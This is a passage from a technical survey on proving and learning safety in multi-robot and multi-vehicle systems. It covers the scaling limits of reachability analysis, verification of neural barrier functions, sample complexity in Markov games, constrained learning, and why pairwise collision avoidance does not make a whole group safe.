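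Chen and colleagues call the direct computation intractable for more than two vehicles. They prove safety for three by combining pairwise solutions with a rule for which vehicle avoids which. *A Tree Structure Approach to Reachability Analysis* (2022) states that grid methods on standard computers are usually limited to four state variables.

These figures apply to one method and do not prove that every method needs as much computation. Several kinds of structure allow a solver to use less. If the dynamics split into subsystems, a solver can treat each on its own small grid. The usual model of a quadrotor near hover has ten state variables, four for each horizontal direction and two for the vertical. One grid for all ten would need about 10¹⁷ points, while three separate grids need 12.5 million in total. Bansal and colleagues report exact reachable sets for such a quadrotor. When subsystems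 influence one another more strongly, a solver can treat the other subsystems' states as disturbances, which keeps the guarantee but makes it more conservative. For linear dynamics, the generalised Hopf formula gives V at a single state by solving an optimisation problem, without a grid.

Another option is to impose structure, as in sequential path planning, which Bansal and colleagues also describe. The vehicles have a strict order of priority, and each plans around the space and time that higher-priority vehicles have reserved, so N vehicles need N separate computations instead of one joint computation. The lowest-priority vehicles are at a disadvantage because they must plan around all the others. Even so, *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) describes grid methods as often intractable for coupled multi-agent systems, despite decomposition.

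### Verifying a neural network

The size of the joint state and other hardness results concern different problems, so avoiding one may do nothing about the rest. Researchers often mention them together as if they were one obstacle.

When a certificate or controller is a neural network with ReLU units, which compute max(0, z), verifying it means determining whether any input in a given region makes the output violate a given bound. This problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed violation quickly, but an algorithm that quickly solved the problem for every network could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm.

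The proof rests on the fact that such networks can encode logical formulas. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each logical variable. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

$$1 - \max\big(0,\ 1 - A - B - (1 - C)\big),$$

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Add up all m clauses, then subtract $A - \max(0, 2A - 1)$ for each variable A, a term that is positive unless A is exactly 0 or 1. The output reaches m exactly if some assignment makes the whole formula true. Proving that the output always stays below m therefore means proving that the formula has no solution.

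The theorem is about networks of growing size, not directly about agents. Its worst case also requires many inputs. A layer of 64 ReLU units has 2⁶⁴ conceivable on–off patterns, but with two inputs at most 2,081 of them can occur, because each unit switches along a straight line and 64 lines cut the plane into at most that many regions. With six inputs, the limit is about 83 million. If all robots run the same small network on local measurements, its size does not depend on N. However, the safety condition can still involve many robots' states, and these additional inputs may make the problem hard again.

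Garg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet applied such verification to multi-agent systems, partly because of its complexity. For smooth units such as sine or tanh, the problem is harder than NP-complete. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues point out in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) that the exact version is undecidable in general, so their solver works to a small tolerance.

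### Deciding from different observations

Agents that see different things face a harder problem, even if there are only two of them. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied agents that share a reward but each act on their own partial observations. They proved that deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given expected reward over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. Even checking a proposed solution to such a problem may take exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the problem, and unlike the similar claim about NP-complete problems, this result doesn't depend on the unproven assumption that P ≠ NP.

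Exact computation is hard because a policy must specify an action for every possible history of observations. Suppose two robots each get one of two sensor readings before each of ten decisions. Each robot can encounter 2,046 histories. With two actions available, each has 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, and how good each one is depends on the other robot's policy. Deciding whether a joint policy can reach a given reward threshold includes deciding whether a safe one exists. If each collision has a reward of −1 and the threshold is zero, only a collision-free joint policy reaches it.

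If the robots share every observation immediately, they become a single decision maker and this source of hardness disappears. If they can also observe the full state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which a computer can solve in time polynomial in the number of joint states. But ten robots on a floor of 100 cells have about 10²⁰ joint states, so the size of the state space remains a difficulty even with full communication. A designer can also settle for a method that may miss a working policy when one exists. For example, robots that each have a private lane can avoid collisions without observing one another, though they may waste a lot of floor.

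### The quadratic program

A centralised safety filter takes much less computation than exact safety methods. For N robots with two velocity inputs each, it has 2N variables and at most N(N − 1)/2 barrier constraints, one per pair. The problem is convex, so solvers can find its optimum in polynomial time. With dense matrices, the main step of each iteration takes time roughly proportional to N³, so with ten times as many robots, each iteration takes about a thousand times as long. This may be too slow for a controller that must respond a hundred times per second. Sparse solvers reduce the time if each robot has only a few neighbours.

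However, the filter only finds an input for the current state. It relies on a proof, covering the whole joint state space, that the barrier function is valid and that all constraints have a common solution wherever the system may go. The optimization problem can also easily become nonconvex, for example if it includes a left-or-right passing choice for each pair of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ combinations of choices.

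### Neural approximations of the value function

Much recent work keeps the Hamilton–Jacobi equation and drops the grid. DeepReach, the method on which many of these papers build, represents V by a neural network and trains it to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled states. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives the form

$$V_\theta(x,t) = g(x) + (T-t)\,\Pi_\theta(x,t),$$

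where $\Pi_\theta$ is the network. The condition at time T then holds automatically, and training extends the solution backwards in time from there. Memory no longer grows exponentially, but accuracy at the boundary of the safe set, where it matters most, becomes harder to achieve as systems grow more complex.

Such methods can handle far more dimensions than grids can. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) tests its solver on networks with 40 and 80 state variables, and on two vehicles that meet at a bottleneck caused by a third, stranded vehicle. Its error rates come from comparing the learned value function with what the learned policy does in simulation. This is a useful consistency check, but it cannot measure how far the value function or the policy is from the true solution, which nobody can compute at that size.

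Some researchers train the network to be cautious. They try to learn a subsolution, a function that stays below the true V, so that every state it classifies as safe is safe. *ConDR* (2026) adds this approach to DeepReach for systems whose true value function is infeasible to compute. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) tests the idea on a quadrotor with ten state variables flying among spheres. Starting from states classified as safe, the quadrotor collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs, depending on the room, compared with 0.10% to 13.2% for DeepReach trained separately on each scene. In unfamiliar surroundings, the method classified some safe states as unsafe, while the two methods it was compared with kept larger safe sets and had more collisions.

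These are large improvements, but some collisions remain, so the training did not guarantee safety. The results are also for a single quadrotor among fixed obstacles. In a fleet with similar failure rates, the chance of at least one collision would grow with the number of quadrotors.

How can one bound the error of such a network? Solanki and colleagues prove that if the network misses the condition at time T by at most ε₁ and the equation itself by at most ε₂, at every state and time in the region of interest, then

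$$|V_\theta(x,t) - V(x,t)| \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 (T-t).$$

States where $V_\theta$ exceeds the right-hand side are then certainly safe. The theorem holds in any number of dimensions. The hard part is establishing the two bounds everywhere, not just at samples. To do this, they use dReal, a solver that either finds a candidate violation or proves that none exists. When it finds one, they retrain the network near that point and check again.

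Their worked example has the same position and velocity dynamics as the wall robot and a network with 16 hidden neurons. Certifying a total error of 0.30 took 1,367 seconds. At 0.27, dReal found a counterexample within 22 seconds, and after retraining the check succeeded in 2,735 seconds. Certifying 0.243 took another 5,537 seconds, or about an hour and a half, for a system with only two state variables. They could not train the network to reach the next target, 0.2187. Even 0.243 is a loose bound, because the function describing their initial set ranges only from −0.5 at its centre to 0 at its edge.

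A probabilistic safety check takes less computation than an exact one. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) use scenario optimisation to certify a coarse, cautious part of the learned safe set in advance. During operation, their method refines this part locally, recovering some states that the initial global check excluded, and switches between the learned policy and a model-based controller. The method improved success rates in simulated drone races.

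### Bounding a neural barrier function piece by piece

Neural barrier functions need a similar check. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the exact nonlinear condition with a simpler, more conservative one. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three). On each simplex, they compute linear upper and lower bounds layer by layer for the network's output and its gradient, which appears in the barrier inequality. They bound the dynamics in the same way. The condition then reduces to a linear inequality, which they need to check only at the corners because a linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner. If the bounds are too loose to prove or refute the condition, the algorithm splits the simplex along its longest edge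 and tries again.

They compared this with dReal on the same networks. Each row below is a different benchmark with two to four state variables.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Bound propagation | Regions examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | no result |
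| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | no result |

The method certified the whole state space in all six cases on a modest graphics card. The largest network had 512 neurons, which is progress over the practical limit of a few hundred that Garg and colleagues had given for network verification. But verification took from under two seconds to 36 minutes for networks with the same two layers of 64 neurons, which suggests that the system being checked affects the time at least as much as the network does.

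Vertovec and colleagues claim that their method scales to larger networks, but they don't claim that it scales to more state variables, and each added agent brings more of these. A standard way of cutting an n-dimensional box into simplices produces n! pieces. One robot with two positions and two velocities has a four-dimensional state, which gives 24 pieces. Three such robots have a twelve-dimensional joint state, which gives 479 million pieces before any are split further. Other ways of cutting produce fewer pieces, but the number still rises steeply with the dimension.

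### Sparse and symmetric systems

Worst-case results describe the hardest instances, and a warehouse is unlikely to be one of them. Most robots there are far apart, all may be the same model, and they are not arranged to encode a logic problem. If each robot interacts only with a few neighbours and all robots run the same controller, then checking one neighbourhood could cover a fleet of any size. This is a fair objection to treating NP-completeness as a reason to give up, and the methods that verify one agent at a time depend on such structure.

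Sparsity stops the exponent from growing with N, but the exponent can still be large. A robot and its six neighbours, all moving at constant speed, have 18 relative coordinates, which require a grid of about 4 × 10³⁰ points. Treating the six neighbours as interchangeable reduces this by a factor of at most 720. Exact computation becomes practical only if the problem splits further, for example into pairs, and this requires a proof that keeping each pair safe keeps the whole group safe.

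The structure itself also needs a proof. "At most six neighbours" is a statement about the joint state, and a traffic jam can make it false. If robots stay at least $r_s$ apart, geometry guarantees that no more than 24 others fit within $2r_s$ of any one of them, but that is four times the number the designer had hoped for. The designer can use this limit even though the proof is meant to establish the minimum distance, by assuming that distance holds up to the first violation and showing that no first violation can occur. Symmetry can also fail, for instance when one robot's brakes wear out before the others'.

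Garg and colleagues add that the pattern of connections, and sometimes the number of agents, changes while the system runs, so a proof for one pattern may not cover the next. Their example is keeping a group of robots in radio contact. If the links are fixed, each linked pair only has to stay within range, which the robots can check pair by pair. If links can form and break, the group is connected exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing the whole network is positive, and the robots must compute that eigenvalue together.

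## How many samples it takes to learn how many agents behave

Exact safety computation requires the designer to know the dynamics. When agents must instead learn from data how their surroundings and neighbours behave, the amount of data they need can also grow exponentially with the number of agents, and a faster computer does not reduce it.

Sample complexity is the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and mostly covers single agents with finitely many states and actions. Its chapter on extensions covers Markov games, the usual model for several agents learning in a shared environment.

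In a Markov game, N agents interact over episodes of H steps. At each step h, the agents observe the joint state s, one of S possible states, and act simultaneously, with agent i choosing one of its $A_i$ actions. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ determine the probability $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state s', and agent i receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The value $V_i^{\pi}$ is agent i's expected total reward over an episode when the agents follow the joint policy π. Rewards may differ between agents, so the model covers both competing and cooperating agents.

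### The curse of multiagents

Suppose ten robots move on a grid, and each can stay put or step in one of four directions. They have 50 individual actions in total, but 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions.

The obvious way to learn such a game is to try every joint action in every state many times, count where the system goes, and plan with the estimated probabilities. Chen, Chi and colleagues give the number of samples that this plug-in method needs, up to constants and logarithms, as

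$$\frac{H^4\, S \prod_{i=1}^{N} A_i}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is the permitted error. An eleventh robot multiplies the product of action counts by five. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, call this growth the curse of multiagents.

The error ε needs a definition, because agents with different rewards have no single best policy. Game theorists use equilibria instead. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose their actions independently of one another in each state, and no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. The equilibrium gap measures how far a joint policy is from this:

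$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \max_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \Big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except i. A policy with a gap of at most ε is an ε-approximate equilibrium.

In general, no method can find a Nash equilibrium with far fewer samples than the plug-in method. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, derive this from a theorem by Aviad Rubinstein about very simple games, with one state, one step and two actions per agent. In each query, the learner chooses a joint action and sees the exact rewards. Even so, there are constants ε₀ and c such that any algorithm that finds an ε₀-approximate Nash equilibrium in every such game, with failure probability at most $2^{-cN}$, needs a number of queries exponential in N.

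That failure probability is unrealistically strict for large N, but relaxing it doesn't help. If an algorithm succeeded half the time with few queries, one could run it repeatedly and test each answer by sampling. This would add only a polynomial number of queries, which would contradict the theorem.

The premise "every such game" matters more, because the theorem allows each agent's reward to depend on the joint action in an arbitrary way. A fleet with one common reward is much easier. It is a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy. Song and colleagues give an algorithm for these games that reduces the task to single-agent learning. The number of samples it needs to find an approximate Nash equilibrium depends on the sum of the action counts instead of their product, but it grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

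### Learning separately with V-learning

For agents with different rewards, one can also settle for a weaker equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium, which allows agents to share randomness. For example, two robots that reach a doorway from opposite sides may both enter if each randomises on its own, but not if they share a random number that decides who goes first. The equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by committing, before seeing the shared signal, to a policy that ignores it. Every Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not vice versa.

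Jin and colleagues showed that agents can learn this kind of equilibrium separately. In their algorithm, V-learning, each agent stores for every state and step an estimate $V_h(s)$ of its future reward and a probability for each of its own actions. On the t-th visit to state s at step h, it acts, observes its reward r and the next state s′, and updates

$$V_h(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,V_h(s) + \alpha_t\big(r + V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_t\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{H+1}{H+t}.$$

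The bonus $\beta_t$ shrinks with the number of visits and keeps the estimate optimistic, so the agent continues to explore. The agent then adjusts its action probabilities with an adversarial bandit algorithm, which guarantees that it does almost as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, even if an opponent chooses the losses. The shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{A_i/t}$.

This is why an agent can disregard the others' actions. Their changing behaviour just produces another sequence of losses, and the guarantee depends only on how many actions the agent itself has. In a one-step game, after many rounds, no agent could have done noticeably better by always playing one fixed action. Suppose a past round is then picked at random and every agent repeats what it did in that round. No agent can gain much by committing to a fixed action instead, so this joint policy is an approximate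 coarse correlated equilibrium. V-learning extends the argument backwards through the H steps using the values.

For the full game, Jin and colleagues prove that about $H^5 S A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes suffice, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. The agents need not communicate during training. To use the result afterwards, each agent must store its old policies, and all of them need one broadcast of a random seed so that they replay the same past episodes.

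Later algorithms remove some of these inconveniences. The algorithm in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) learns policies that depend only on the current state and step. Q-FTRL, from *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2022), does too and needs fewer samples for long episodes, but it requires a simulator that can start from any state. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

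| Method | Data needed | Action factor for ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in model, with simulator | $H^4 S \prod A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples | 9,765,625 |
| V-learning | $H^5 S A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | 5 |
| Cui and colleagues | $H^6 S^2 A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | 5 |
| Q-FTRL, with simulator | $H^4 S \sum A_i/\varepsilon^2$ samples | 50 |

Chen, Chi and colleagues prove that every method needs at least about $H^4 S A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples. They conjecture that some algorithm needs only about that many, which would change the 50 in the last row to 5, but the question is open.

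A general theory of which multi-agent problems need few samples may be out of reach. For single agents, researchers have a complexity measure that is necessary and sufficient for learning from few samples. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster et al., 2023) extends this measure to many agents and finds a gap between the upper and lower bounds that no reasonable measure can close. It also shows that the multi-agent problem is equivalent to that of a single agent who never observes its reward. This makes sense because each agent sees the reward it received but not what it could have gained by deviating.

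### What an equilibrium guarantees about safety

All the bounds in the table contain S, the number of joint states. With 100 cells, each additional robot multiplies S by about 100, so ten robots have 10²⁰ joint states. Each additional robot multiplies the plug-in method's bound by about 500, a factor of 100 from the states and 5 from the actions. V-learning removes only the factor of 5. These algorithms avoid the exponential growth from joint actions, but for robots on a floor the growth from joint states is larger, and it remains.

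Function approximation is the usual way to handle large state spaces. Cui and colleagues describe each agent's situation by d numbers, called features, and assume that the agent's value, averaged over the other agents' behaviour, is a linear function of these features. The bound then contains d instead of S and grows only polynomially with the number of agents. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extends V-learning in a similar way. The bound of Cui and colleagues grows as 1/ε⁴, which *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) improves to 1/ε² without a polynomial dependence on the number of actions.

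These are real advances, but their assumption is hard to satisfy. The designer must know suitable features for each agent in advance, and linearity has to hold for a class of policies that the other agents might use. If the features list every state and action separately, the assumption holds automatically, but then d is S times $A_{\max}$ and the features give no advantage. Nobody has shown that a short list of features can describe ten robots on a crowded floor accurately enough to meet the assumption.

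Even an exact Nash equilibrium can be unsafe. For example, three robots reach a junction with room for one, and all three receive a reward of 0 if two or more enter together and 1 otherwise. If all three always enter, no robot can improve its reward by changing only its own policy, because the other two would still collide. This joint policy is therefore an equilibrium with a gap of zero, but it causes a collision every time. Choosing different reward weights would not help, because the reward depends only on safety. Penalizing each robot only for its own collisions would remove this equilibrium, but the robots would no longer share a reward.

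Detecting rare collisions also takes many samples. If each collision counts as 1, distinguishing a policy that collides in one episode out of 1,000 from one that never does requires ε below 0.001, which makes the factor 1/ε² greater than a million. All of these bounds apply only to the policy at the end of training and don't limit how many collisions the agents cause while they learn.

### Violations during learning

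A constrained Markov game has costs and budgets as well as rewards. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), most existing work is on cooperating agents. Bounds on constraint violations by several agents during training appear to be rare.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has one. The method puts a price λ on collisions and adjusts it after each episode, with step size η, according to how far the team's average collision cost was from its threshold. Adding up the violations of K episodes gives at most a constant times

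$$\frac{(\lambda_0 - \lambda^*)^2}{\eta} + \eta K,$$

where λ₀ is the initial price and λ* the ideal one. A small step size leaves the price wrong for a long time, and a large one makes it overshoot. With η proportional to 1/√K, both terms grow as √K. Leaving the constant aside, 10,000 episodes then permit a total violation of 100, or 0.01 per episode on average. The total keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

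An episode with few collisions cannot offset a bad one in this sum, which makes the bound stricter than many. However, the paper supports it with a proof sketch, and the constraint applies to the team's average. If each robot in a collision incurs a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.02, a team of 100 robots can have one collision between a pair in every episode without violating the constraint. Because the cost is averaged, the same bound allows a team ten times as large to incur ten times as much total cost above the threshold.

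Results for single agents are more advanced. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) bounds the total violation over K episodes by a term that grows as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, plus terms for optimisation error and for slack in the budget. The total violation is the positive part of the summed differences between each episode's cost and the budget, so a run in which half the episodes cost nothing and the other half cost twice the budget has no violation.

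One could treat a fleet as a single agent and apply this bound to it. Since the total cost of an H-step episode is at most H, the bound is informative only once K exceeds about SAH. For one robot with 100 cells, five actions and 20 steps, this threshold is 10,000 episodes, and for ten such robots it is about 2 × 10²⁸.

A designer who already has a safe policy can get a stronger guarantee. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) guarantees zero violation in every episode for a single agent by falling back on that policy when necessary. The number of fallbacks grows only logarithmically. However, the constraint is still only on an expected cost. A fleet would need a joint policy that is known to be safe, such as staying parked if all robots start at rest and well apart.

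### Learning the joint dynamics

So far the agents learned values or policies. Many of the safety methods for physical systems instead need a model of the dynamics with a bound on its error. Gaussian processes are a common choice, because they predict a mean $\mu_n(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$ from n measurements. If the unknown function f is smooth enough, a standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

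$$|f(x) - \mu_n(x)| \le \Big(B + R\sqrt{2(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}\Big)\,\sigma_n(x)$$

for every x. B limits the complexity of f, R describes the measurement noise, and $\gamma_n$ is the most that n measurements could reveal about f.

Both factors get worse as the number of inputs d grows. For the most common kernel, the squared exponential, the known upper limit on $\gamma_n$ grows as $(\ln n)^{d+1}$, so each additional input contributes another factor of ln n. The standard deviation is the more serious problem because it is small only near measured points. If five values of each state variable give adequate coverage, one robot with four state variables requires 5⁴ = 625 measurements, and ten such robots, with forty variables, require 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷. Real systems rarely visit their whole state space, and smooth functions need fewer points, but no sensible correction reduces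 this number to a feasible one.

Structure in the system reduces the number of measurements needed. If the robots don't affect one another's motion, ten separate models with 625 measurements each are enough. If the robots are also identical, 625 measurements in total are enough. In the line of cars, the air resistance of one car may depend only on its speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. With these three inputs, 125 measurements are enough for a line of any length. Guaranteeing all N models at once is only slightly harder, because the union bound just replaces δ with δ/N inside the logarithm.

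The saving shrinks quickly when more neighbours matter. A robot and six neighbours have 28 state variables, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values. If the neighbours' effects add up, as one might assume for the air flow around drones, a model of one pair is enough. But the guarantee then depends on that assumption, which tests with two drones cannot confirm. Methods that ignore distant agents make a related assumption.

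Identical agents can also pool what they learn. Chen, Chi and colleagues analyse a federated scheme in which each agent learns from its own samples and a server periodically averages the agents' estimates. In their bound, the number of samples each agent needs is inversely proportional to the number of agents. This number is lower than the known figure for one agent working alone only when there are more than roughly 1/(1 − γ) agents, which is about 100 for a discount factor γ of 0.99. The analysis assumes that each agent draws independent samples of the same environment. Robots that share a floor get in each other's way, so their data do not meet this condition.

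Safe operation also limits which situations the data cover. If a safety filter keeps drones two metres apart, they never record what happens at one metre. The model's predictions are then most uncertain for close encounters, where errors are most dangerous, and this uncertainty forces the filter to keep a wide margin.

### Why data go stale

An agent that models only its own actions absorbs the others into its picture of the environment. The transition probabilities it experiences are

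$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

an average over what the other agents do. When they change their policies, the average changes, although the physics has not.

Suppose a robot has entered a doorway 1,000 times with another robot on the far side. The other robot gave way 90% of the time, and the two collided the other 100 times. Then the other robot learns to be more assertive and gives way only 20% of the time. After another 100 entries, with 80 collisions, the risk estimated from the full record is 180 out of 1,100, or about 16%, while the true risk is now 80%.

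A model of P itself, with all agents' actions as inputs, would have stayed accurate. It could have predicted a collision whenever both robots enter, however likely that is. But the number of joint actions it needs data on grows exponentially with the number of agents unless the coupling is sparse. Modelling only one's own actions takes few samples, but they soon become outdated. Much of the theory in this area tries to avoid this trade-off.

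V-learning adapts to the other agents' changing behavior partly by giving older samples less weight. With H = 20, the sample from the thousandth visit to a state has a weight of about 2% in the update, compared with 0.1% in a plain average. Cui and colleagues go further with policy replay, which stores old policies instead of old data and uses them to collect a fresh data set each time, so that the samples reflect how the other agents act now. Their algorithm also holds policies fixed for many episodes to keep the environment almost stationary. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* identifies this as the reason for the algorithm's slow rate of 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, this factor is 10,000, while 1/ε² is 100.

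Cui and colleagues point out that independent learners, which model only their own actions, perform surprisingly well in experiments, even though changes in the other agents' policies ought to prevent them from learning. But good average results do not provide an error bound that a safety proof could use. Policy replay requires the designer to control every agent during training, and nobody can make human drivers or another manufacturer's robots hold their policies fixed while the designer collects data.

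## Why safety between every pair does not make the group safe

Designers often solve the safety problem for one pair of vehicles and apply the solution to every pair in the group, because two vehicles are few enough for a reachability grid and a thorough data set. If no two vehicles collide, the group has no collisions. But a safe manoeuvre for each pair does not guarantee one for the group, because a vehicle belongs to many pairs and can carry out only one manoeuvre at a time.

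Three cars are in an alley too narrow for passing. The middle car stands still, and the other two approach it from opposite sides at 2 m/s, each 1.7 m away. Every car can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and no two may come within 1 m of each other. If the left car brakes while the middle car moves away from it, the gap between them shrinks by 0.5 m, which is less than the 0.7 m available. The same is true of the right car. But the middle car cannot move away from both at once. Even if both outer cars brake fully, each travels another metre before stopping, which leaves them 1.4 m apart with the middle car between them. At least one of them is then no more than 0.7 m from the middle car, which violates the 1 m minimum.

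*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can also happen on an open floor. If the outer robots approach slowly enough, swerving does not help, and no controller, even one that commands all three robots, can keep them apart.

### Three vehicles and a rule for who avoids whom

The three-vehicle proof that Chen and colleagues published in 2016 starts from a safety level $s_{ij}$ for each ordered pair of vehicles, which is the reachability value function evaluated at vehicle i's position and heading relative to vehicle j. If $s_{ij}$ is positive, vehicle i can stay out of j's danger zone forever, whatever j does, by applying a known avoidance input. That input guarantees avoidance of only one other vehicle, so the group also needs a way to assign who avoids whom.

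They use a small integer program. Let $z_{ij} = 1$ mean that vehicle i avoids vehicle j. At each moment the program solves

$$\max_{z} \sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij} z_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_{ij} + z_{ji} \le 1, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} \le 1, \qquad z_{ij} \in \{0,1\}.$$

One avoiding vehicle is enough to keep a pair safe, so the constraint on $z_{ij} + z_{ji}$ stops both from using their manoeuvre on each other. The constraint on the sum over j lets each vehicle avoid at most one other. The reward $c_{ij}$ is −1 if $s_{ij}$ is above a threshold, so vehicles that are far apart ignore each other. Below the threshold, the rewards favour a cycle in which 1 avoids 2 (reward 36), 2 avoids 3 (25) and 3 avoids 1 (16). The rewards for the reverse assignments are 4 (2 avoids 1), 1 (3 avoids 2) and 9 (1 avoids 3).

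If $s_{12}$, $s_{23}$ and $s_{31}$ are non-negative at the start, they stay non-negative forever. Chen and colleagues proved this theorem case by case and also checked every case by enumeration. *Reachability-based Safe Planning for Multi-Vehicle Systems with Multiple Targets* (Shih and El Ghaoui, 2021) later gave the general condition that each reward in the cycle must exceed the sum of the positive rewards for the opposite direction. Here the smallest reward in the cycle is 16, and the opposite ones add up to at most 14.

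This implies that responsibility for a pair never passes from one vehicle to the other. Suppose vehicle 3 is in conflict with vehicle 1 but the program's optimal solution does not assign it to avoid vehicle 1. Cancelling all the opposite assignments would lose at most 14, and adding "3 avoids 1" would gain 16. The assignments in the cycle never clash with one another, so the changed solution is permitted and better, which contradicts optimality. The same reasoning covers the other two pairs. A switch could be unsafe because the level $s_{21}$ may turn negative while vehicle 1 avoids vehicle 2, and vehicle 2 could then no longer guarantee the pair's safety if it had to take over.

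The proof stops at three vehicles because pairs outnumber vehicles in any larger group. If each of N vehicles avoids one other, they cover at most N of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Three vehicles form three pairs, so all can be covered, but four vehicles form six pairs and eight form 28. Four vehicles need not collide, since many pairs are usually far apart and one turn may happen to avoid two vehicles. But the method has no guarantee when too many pairs are in conflict at once, and Chen and colleagues claim none beyond three vehicles.

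In simulation, three to eight vehicles started on a circle, all facing its centre, with 200 randomised runs for each number of vehicles. The baseline was a purely pairwise rule: each vehicle avoids whichever other vehicle has the lowest safety level. This rule can fail even with three vehicles. In one example, vehicles 1 and 3 avoided each other and vehicle 2 avoided vehicle 1, so neither vehicle 2 nor vehicle 3 was avoiding the other. When those two came close, they switched to avoiding each other, which let vehicles 1 and 3 drift together. The switching continued until vehicles entered each other's danger zones.

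All three vehicles reached their targets safely in every run with the integer program. For larger groups, the program did better than the baseline on average and resolved a difficult case with eight vehicles. It needed little extra computation, taking 25.5 seconds for a run with eight vehicles, compared with 22.9 for the baseline.

### Extending the theorem, and what it costs

*A Hybrid Framework for Multi-Vehicle Collision Avoidance* (Dhinakaran, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends any method that works for N vehicles to N + 1 by treating the extra vehicle as an outsider. While the other N resolve their conflict, the outsider is safe as long as it is in potential conflict with at most one of them, because it can then use the pairwise manoeuvre. The region it must avoid is a set in its own few state variables, so the computation remains small. If no vehicle can serve as a safe outsider, one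 of them has to leave, for example by changing altitude, which robots on a warehouse floor cannot do. The method enlarges the danger zones so that there is always time to leave. The demonstration used four vehicles.

Shih and El Ghaoui guarantee safety for any number of vehicles by dividing them into three teams. All members of a team start with the same heading and always apply identical inputs, so their relative positions never change. Each team then counts as one imaginary vehicle with a larger danger zone, so the three-vehicle theorem applies to the teams. In a simulation with 15 vehicles and 16 targets, every vehicle completed its visits safely, and each time step took 0.018 seconds.

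Grouping vehicles into teams has considerable drawbacks. The danger zone between two teams has a radius equal to the permitted distance plus the radii of both teams, which in this simulation made it three times as large as between two single vehicles. Team members also share a route, so one vehicle with a single target had to go with its team to four other targets first. Once a vehicle has finished, it parks at its last target and the method no longer considers it for collision avoidance. The proof also assumes that the members of a team move in exactly the same way, so it doesn't cover a gust that pushes only one of them.

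### How barrier constraints exclude one another

Barrier functions have the same difficulty, and it shows up in the inputs available at a single instant. For robots with limited acceleration, Wu and colleagues use

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2A_{ij}(d_{ij} - D)} - v_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two robots, D the smallest permitted distance, $v_{ij}$ their closing speed and $A_{ij}$ the relative deceleration the two can produce together. If h is non-negative, the pair can stop approaching before reaching D. The barrier inequality then takes the form

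$$n_{ij}^{\top}(u_i - u_j) \ge r_{ij},$$

with $n_{ij}$ the unit vector pointing from j to i and $r_{ij}$ a number computed from the measured states. For a given $u_j$, this permits robot i to choose from one half-plane of accelerations and removes the other. Each further neighbour removes another half-plane. Since the motors limit the robot to a bounded set of accelerations, nothing may be left.

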